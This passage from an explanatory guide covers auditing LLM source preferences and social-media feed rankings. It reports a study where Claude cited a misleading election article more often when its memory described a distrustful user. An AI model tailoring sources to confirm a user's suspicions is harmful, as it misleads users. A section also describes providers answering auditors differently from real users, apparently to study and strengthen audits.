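The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose a model chooses outlet A over outlet B 80% of the time with all else equal. The odds are 4 to 1, so the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. Suppose also that, between two stories from the same outlet, the model chooses the one that is a day fresher 58.7% of the time. A day of freshness is then worth 0.35, and A's name is worth about four days of freshness more than B's (1.39 ÷ 0.35). If B's story is four days fresher than A's, the model should choose each about half the time.

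The auditor can also check the scores' predictions. If the model chooses B over a third outlet, C, at odds of 2 to 1, it should choose A over C at 8 to 1, or 89% of the time. If C wins half of those contests instead, no single set of scores fits the choices, and an exchange rate based on the scores means little. Reporting the results for each order separately also helps, because a model that always picks the first story will choose every outlet exactly half the time overall, which looks the same as having no preference.

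### Which news outlets models pick

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, gave five models 1,340 questions about events of 2024. With each question came two articles about the event, one left-leaning and one right-leaning according to the ratings site AllSides. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and measured the lean of the citations:

lean = (left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations) × 100%

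All five models leaned left, from 5.0% for a small Qwen model to 10.6% for a larger one, with GPT-4o at 9.2%. A lean of 10.6% means about 55 left-leaning citations for every 45 right-leaning ones. Relevance probably doesn't explain the lean, since human raters judged the two articles equally relevant in 94% of the 50 pairs they checked. Dai and colleagues attribute the lean to the outlets' names. The models were poor at judging an article's politics from its text but almost perfect at recognising an outlet's politics from its name.

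Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested the effect of outlet names more directly. They took 3,855 news events from AllSides, each with an article from the left, the centre and the right, and had 12 models pick the article that best met journalistic standards. Most of the larger models picked right-leaning articles less often when they could see the outlets' names. When the researchers put the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets on right-leaning articles, the models still tended to pick the articles carrying those names. Telling the models to ignore preconceptions about outlets did little to reduce the skew and sometimes increased it.

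The swaps show that an outlet's name affects the model's choices, but not why. The instructions called for good journalism, and an outlet's reputation for accuracy is relevant to that. A model that favours outlets with strong reputations will also appear to favour one political side if those outlets lean that way.

Both studies used models that are now old. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, with five questions about the American midterm elections. For each question, a simulated search tool always returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and one containing a false claim or conspiracy theory. The first three citations leaned left for all six models, most strongly for GPT-6.1 Sol, which on average cited about one more left-leaning than right-leaning article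 among its first three.

Hagar then added one sentence to the model's memory of the user and ran 3,000 trials in all. A sentence saying that the user liked a particular publisher raised the chance that the publisher appeared among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. A sentence identifying the user as a Republican moved citations to the right, equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. A sentence about a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the content of the memory mattered.

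Another memory described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misleading article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%, while OpenAI's three models never cited it. Citing an article doesn't necessarily mean endorsing it. An auditor who tests a model without any memory will therefore miss differences between what users with different memories see.

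### What a source's name stands for

A model's preference for a source could reflect a guess about information the model doesn't have. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this with 12 language models that searched the live web for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements but came from different sites, and rotated each list of results so that every item appeared once in every position. Because a language model could select both items or neither, they used a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties.

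Every model preferred some sites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. All 12 preferred Walmart, for example, but only two preferred Target. In some pairs, one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, an agent that selected only one item typically chose the worse one 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, the figure was 2%.

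Song and colleagues swapped the sites' names but kept each item's title and description the same, to isolate the effect of the name. For every model in all three areas, the same item did better under a preferred name, though a few of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Missing prices explained part of the preference. Some agents reasoned that a familiar shop is usually cheap, and when the researchers added an identical price to both products, all five models they tested chose the preferred shop less often, by 3 to 28 points. An auditor who finds that a model treats a name as worth four days of freshness should therefore check whether that value changes when the model is given the information it may have been inferring from the name.

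Training can create such a preference without anyone intending it. The researchers invented pairs of shops and trained three small models to choose the product that better met a request. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. When each shop had the better product in half the examples, the models showed no preference.

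### Are the preferences stable?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied forced choices to much larger questions than which shop to use. They had models choose between outcomes in many scenarios, then tested whether the choices fitted a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. The choices of more capable models fitted better, and the researchers concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models improve. A utility function also implies exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country count the same as one life in another.

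Such rates can change a lot even when the order of the countries stays the same. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, the rate is exp(gap between the countries ÷ weight on the logarithm), as with the casualty ratios in news coverage. With a gap of 0.7 and a weight of 0.5, the rate is exp(1.4), or about 4 lives to 1. If a different wording halves the weight but leaves the gap unchanged, the rate becomes exp(2.8), or about 16 to 1.

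Experiments on source preferences show that wording and format can change a model's choices. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name but 53% under its X handle. Models also responded differently to the year a source was established than to its equivalent age in years. Some rankings changed with the type of question. GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to sources with many followers when choosing between articles.

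These findings are compatible with the evidence of coherence, because a model's choices can be consistent under each wording and still change from one wording to another. A good fit to a utility function therefore supports a claim about a model's values only if the function stays roughly the same across formats. A forced choice also makes a model answer even when it has no preference, so a slight habit can look like a ranking. Offering "no preference" as an answer would help reveal when this happens.

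Some preferences do persist. In the study by Song and colleagues, telling models that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices barely changed their choices, and the instruction to ignore outlets' reputations also failed. But consistent output can hide changes inside a model. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) changed one detail about a user, such as gender, and kept the user's history of books, films or games the same. Some recommendation lists stayed similar even though the model's internal representation of the request had shifted considerably. A model like this might look stable in one test but not in another.

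### A restaurant audit with a full list of candidates

Forced choices can't show which options a product never suggests on its own. To measure this, *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) listed all 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars that Google showed in two areas of Bali. It then put 96 requests to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, such as one from a remote worker looking for a quiet café, and collected 2,208 answers. Norly, which sells tools for improving businesses' visibility in AI answers, funded and conducted the research, but published its analysis plan before the main data collection.

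The four systems never recommended 85.6% of the venues. Pitenin compared the recommended venues with a sample of those never recommended, using odds ratios, where 1 means that a feature made no difference. For features measured on a scale, such as star rating, the ratio shows how the odds of being recommended change when the feature increases by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Appearing in an answer | Coming first in the answer |
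|---|---|---|
| Own website | 1.92 | 1.33 |
| Number of reviews | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Listed price | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| Mentions on the web | 1.44 | 0.92 |
| Star rating | 0.89 | 1.17 |

The 0.89 and 0.92 are not statistically distinguishable from 1, so star ratings had no detectable effect on whether a venue appeared. Among the venues that did appear, a higher rating helped a venue come first. Pitenin contrasts this with a forced-choice experiment on hotels by Baig and colleagues, in which a top rating raised the chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points. The two results are compatible because the experiment showed the model all the hotels it could choose from.

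An early version of the analysis also suggested that a listing on Foursquare, an open database of places, helped a venue appear, with an odds ratio of 1.70. After Pitenin corrected errors in how the software matched names in the answers to venues on the list, the ratio fell to 0.84. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 1.13, so there is no clear effect in either direction.

The errors mattered because they were more common for venues that Foursquare didn't list. Suppose there are 100 listed and 100 unlisted venues, and the assistants recommend 20 of each. If the software fails to recognise half of the recommended unlisted venues, the auditor counts 20 listed venues and only 10 unlisted ones. The odds ratio is then (20 ÷ 80) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) = 2.25, even though the assistants recommended both groups at the same rate.

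Another error came from how venues got onto the list. Pitenin added 70 of them only after an assistant had mentioned them, using a method that didn't collect opening hours. Venues with listed hours then seemed less likely to be recommended (0.54), because the 70 without listed hours were almost all recommended by design.

The answers varied a lot too. When Pitenin repeated a request word for word, only 22% to 45% of the venues named in either answer appeared in both, depending on the system. Rephrasing the request lowered the overlap further, from 40% to 19% for Perplexity. But answers collected two weeks later differed no more than repeats within the original week. Averaging over many repeats and wordings can therefore show a lasting tendency, even though single answers are unreliable.

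### Do invented choices predict what a product shows?

The left lean in forced choices also appears in real use. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from users' conversations with OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models between March and May 2025. About 9% were to news outlets. Most of these were centrist, but left-leaning outlets received 20 to 48 citations for every one to a right-leaning outlet, depending on the company.

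That is far more lopsided than the 55 to 45 split that Dai and colleagues found when a model chose between one article from each side. The studies classified outlets differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a mild preference between two articles is unlikely to produce a gap this large by itself. The search step may have supplied few right-leaning articles. Yang's data don't distinguish the effect of that step from the effect of the model's choice.

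The lean isn't universal either. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* examined an Icelandic service that searched the open web. Of the service's 153 citations to outlets in a national media survey, 57% went to those with right-leaning audiences.

The sources a product cites can differ greatly from its model's preferences. The BBC ranked highly in the choices that Khan and colleagues collected, but the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, found that ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it in answers to news questions, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. Google's AI Overviews cited it in 52.5% of answers and Perplexity in 36%. IPPR (2026) points out that AI companies pay for some outlets' content and leave out others that block access, and that a tool's sources can change overnight. Forced choices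 between the BBC and the Guardian would not have revealed this, however many were collected.

Forced choices are a better guide to what happens once an item is among the candidates. The strongest evidence comes from Song and colleagues, because the preferences they measured in live search results also appeared when they swapped the names. To test a commercial product this way, an auditor would need the full list of pages it retrieved, its hidden instructions and the information it has stored about the user. Companies rarely give outsiders all of these. Hagar's trials used a simple open-source setup instead, so they show how the models respond to a memory but not how often ChatGPT or Claude would store or use one.

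## Judging whether an audit supports its claim

The headline finding of a feed audit often doesn't match what the researchers measured, as is also true of tests of language models. A reader can usually find the mismatch by checking when the researchers collected the data, how they set up the accounts, whether the company knew about the test, and who took part.

### When the platform changes during the study

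The best-documented case is the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues (2023), part of a larger collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes the design. The researchers recruited American adults in August 2020 through invitations at the top of their feeds, then randomly assigned them to the usual algorithmic feed or a chronological one for three months from 24 September. On Facebook, the chronological feed had almost half as much uncivil content but over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers detected no effect on political polarisation.

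Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* In separate data on views of news links, they found that the untrustworthy share fell by about 24% after election day, 3 November, and stayed lower until March. The results from Guess and colleagues therefore may not show that Facebook's algorithm normally protects users from misinformation.

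A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have affected the result. Guess and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or 59.1 for every 100 in the chronological feed. The emergency changes could have affected 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% on those days, its average over the whole experiment was (40 + 51 × 0.76) ÷ 91, or about 87%, of its ordinary level. The ordinary level would then have been 59.1 ÷ 0.87, or about 68 for every 100 in the chronological feed, and the gap would have been 32% instead of 41%.

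This assumes that the emergency changes explain the whole fall and didn't affect the chronological feed. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues add that false claims about the election may have surged at the same time, in which case 24% is an underestimate of the changes' effect.

The algorithm probably also changed after election day. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the changes, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. Meta stopped demoting posts with keywords about voter fraud on 30 November and stopped demoting probable hate speech in early December, then resumed both after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January.

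Meta told the editor of *Science*, which had published the experiment, that the company had been open about the emergency measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them widely. The original authors replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that their conclusions stood.

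That reply is sound but limited. Random assignment still makes the two groups comparable, so the experiment measures the difference between the two feeds in those three months, though not in an ordinary month. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could change its algorithm to look good in a study, but they don't show that Meta did so.

An average over the whole study period can hide a change in the ranking algorithm, so a reader should look for weekly results. If the algorithmic feed shifts suddenly while the chronological one doesn't, the ranking has probably changed.

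A later paper from the same project has this problem too. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% and found no measurable effects on their attitudes or beliefs. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu notes that this meant removing about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, and that Meta had already cleaned up the feed. The result therefore gives little evidence of what a much larger reduction would do.

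### How long a finding lasts

Platforms also change after an audit ends. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated sock-puppet audits more than three years after the originals. The earlier researchers found that following a creator influenced an account's feed most, and that watching a video mattered about as much as liking it. In early 2025, watching had the strongest influence. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were 35% similar in one of the original audits, but only about 10% similar in the new one.

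TikTok's ranking may not explain the whole reversal. When Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data, most of the likes and follows they had made on TikTok's website were missing. If the recommender never received those actions, they couldn't have influenced the feed. But random variation is an unlikely explanation, because the team got similar results when it repeated some tests soon afterwards.

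*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how often a platform changes. The researchers tracked reactions to the Facebook posts of 40 American news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025 and detected 11 abrupt changes, about one every ten months. Reactions to news fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024. The researchers attribute the fall to Meta's decision to demote news, because the news organisations kept posting and reactions to the pages of shops, sports leagues and other non-news organisations rose over the same period. Reactions to news began to recover around the time Meta reversed that policy.

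If such changes came at random at the same average rate, the chance of a year without one would be *e*<sup>−1.2</sup>, or about 30%. This is a rough guide, because the changes became more frequent after Meta began demoting news, and some would not affect a particular finding. Other platforms may change at different rates. X has rebuilt its ranking system and changed how it treats replies since Epstein and colleagues collected their feeds.

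Some claims also stay true longer than others. An exact percentage can be out of date within months, while a claim that a system favours posts likely to draw replies may hold for as long as the system rewards predicted replies. Readers have reason to be wary of a report that describes old data in the present tense or doesn't say when the researchers collected it.

Repeating an audit at intervals shows whether a finding still holds, but the auditor has to record a baseline each time. If posts about rules rise from 20% to 26% of the ranked feed and from 10% to 13% of the chronological one, the amplification ratio is still 2.0, so the accounts people follow are posting more about rules and the ranking amplifies those posts as much as before. The auditor also has to keep the old posts and relabel them whenever the labelling model changes, because a difference caused by the new model could otherwise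 be mistaken for a change in the ranking algorithm.

Continuous audits take a lot of work. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months on their replication, partly because the original code was incomplete or unavailable and TikTok kept changing the structure of its pages. TikTok also banned five of their accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards.

### The auditor's own choices

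An auditor who sets up a sock puppet must decide how many accounts it follows and how far it scrolls. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) argue in *Auditing the audits* that earlier auditors of Twitter set these numbers somewhat arbitrarily. To test how much the numbers matter, they trained models on donated Twitter data to predict likes and retweets, then simulated ranked and chronological timelines for 6,363 French accounts. One of their tests compared the age of the tweets in the two timelines.

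| Simulated audit | Median age, chronological | Median age, ranked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts following 10 to 100 others | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.7 |
| Accounts following a realistic number | 47 minutes | 4.5 hours | 5.8 |
| First 10 tweets of each session | 25 minutes | 4.5 hours | 10.8 |
| First 50 tweets of each session | 67 minutes | 4.5 hours | 4.1 |

All four rows describe the same ranking system. Three quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150 accounts, so an auditor whose sock puppet accounts followed only a few dozen would have greatly underestimated how much older the ranked tweets were.

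The choice of groups and measures also affected political findings. Across all simulated users, ranking favoured right-wing members of parliament over left-wing ones, as Huszár and colleagues had found on Twitter. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti divided users by their politics, ranking mostly favoured politicians who shared the user's views. With ranking, tweets by far-left politicians appeared 34% more often to far-left users, but 10% fewer of those users saw at least one such tweet, so an auditor could honestly report either a gain or a loss depending on the measure.

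The simulation shows that a system with no rule about politics can give the right a larger overall gain. It doesn't refute Twitter's study, because the simulated system used only likes and retweets and showed no posts from strangers.

Preregistration limits this freedom. Researchers publish their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before collecting the main data, so readers can notice if they try several measures and report only the most striking result. An auditor can still preregister unrealistic choices, such as puppets that follow too few accounts. Preregistration also doesn't bind the platform. Guess and colleagues preregistered their experiment, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its algorithm.

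Good reports explain choices that a reader might question. In the restaurant audit, Pitenin limited Claude to two web searches per request to save money. Claude used both in 97.6% of its runs, so the limit may have affected its answers, and Pitenin repeated the analysis without Claude. If a report doesn't explain numbers like this limit, or presents only one measure, readers can't tell how much the result depends on those choices.

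Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues note in *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) that when standards are ambiguous, commercial auditors decide how to apply them, which gives platforms a reason to hire the most lenient one. The audits that EU law requires platforms to pay for carry this risk.

### Platforms that behave well only when tested

A company that knows how an auditor will test it can improve its test results more than its general performance. According to internal documents described in a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta realised that Japanese regulators were checking for scams by searching its public library of adverts. Its staff ran similar searches and removed the fraudulent adverts they found. Japan did not introduce the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared.

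Meta's spokesperson said this was not misleading, because the company removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. Those removals did benefit users, but the regulators' searches no longer gave a fair sample of the remaining adverts, so the regulators could have overestimated the improvement.

Theoretical research on this problem mostly concerns discrimination by automated systems. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) considers an auditor who can question a company's system only through a channel the company provides. If the company recognises the questions, it can give the auditor acceptable answers and treat real users differently, and the auditor can't detect it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) adds that changing a few answers may be enough to hide unfairness.

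Auditors can make such deception harder by comparing the company's answers with records from another source, such as data donated by users, or by preventing the company from learning which questions belong to the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) recommends using prior knowledge of what honest answers would probably look like, so that an implausible set of answers stands out. None of these methods proves the company is honest, because there may be too few donated records and the auditor's expectations may be wrong.

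The theory also describes a worst case, in which the company can recognise every question. A browser extension that records what volunteers see as they browse gives the company much less chance to do this.

An outside audit can show that a system produced a skew, but it can't prove that the system has no skew when it isn't being tested. Readers should be most cautious about a favourable result when the company supplied the data and knew about the study in advance.

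The 2020 election project met both conditions. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the external researchers had full independence and received no payment from the company. Wagner judged the studies rigorous but described the arrangement as "independence by permission", because Meta had influenced the agenda.

### Who the sample leaves out

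People who agree to an audit may differ from those who don't. In another of the election project's experiments, on reshared posts, 193,880 people consented, only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. Iyer reports that participants who kept their normal feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American monthly user. The researchers weighted the results to match the population on features such as predicted ideology and number of friends. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how people who accept monitoring use the platform.

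Small samples can also miss the people with the most unusual feeds. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues measured exposure across all active American adults on Facebook, and UTS reports that untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw. These sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content that the most exposed 2.5% of users saw from pages and groups. A random sample of 715 people, the number in the X study, would include about 18 people from a group of that size, too few for a reliable estimate.

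The device an auditor uses also matters. All the likes and follows missing from the TikTok accounts' data had come from the website, while those from the phone app appeared as expected. An auditor who used only a desktop browser could conclude that likes have little effect on TikTok, even if they matter a lot on phones.

Findings from one country or language may not apply elsewhere. Mosnar and colleagues found that TikTok showed much less similar videos to accounts in different countries than to accounts within the United States, although different alphabets probably explain part of the gap for Ukraine. In Italy, TikTok banned accounts so quickly that the researchers couldn't complete an audit. Pitenin's requests were all in English and concerned two areas of Bali, so they can't show what the assistants recommend to someone asking in Indonesian or about restaurants in Paris.

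The quickest check is to compare the people in the headline with those in the methods section. If the headline is about "users" and the methods section describes "American volunteers who installed a Chrome extension", the report needs to justify generalizing from those volunteers to users.

### A ladder of claims

Auditors can make claims of very different strength from the same set of feeds. Suppose an auditor finds that a feed contains more posts about rules than about caring.

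| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These participants saw more posts about rules | Saved feeds and an estimate of labelling error |
| The feed gave rules more space than the baseline did | A baseline for the same people at the same time |
| The platform's users generally see this | A representative sample across devices, countries and languages, with repeated collection |
| The ranking caused it | The same pool of posts with and without the ranking, or random assignment to feeds |
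| Rewarding replies caused it | A change to the reply weight alone |
| The company prioritises rules over caring | Documents, testimony or decisions that show what its managers intended |

A study can provide strong evidence for one claim but weak evidence for the claim above it in the table. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is good evidence that X's algorithm changed some participants' opinions, but weaker evidence about its effect on users outside the United States or after 2023.

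Even a comparison that uses the same pool of posts can't show whether the system responded to the value itself or to something else about the posts. An experimenter could test this with posts that are alike in tone, topic and author but express different values.

Facebook's experience with the angry reaction is good evidence about one part of a ranking, but it doesn't show that the company wanted to promote misinformation when it chose the reaction's original weight.

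An auditor can report an implicit value priority without establishing intent. To claim that the company itself prioritises rules, the auditor needs evidence about the people who run it. Showing that managers knew about a skew isn't enough, because they may be trying to fix it. Showing that they tested a workable alternative and rejected it because it gave rules less space would be stronger evidence. American Airlines' president gave even more direct evidence by telling Congress why the company had built its reservation system.
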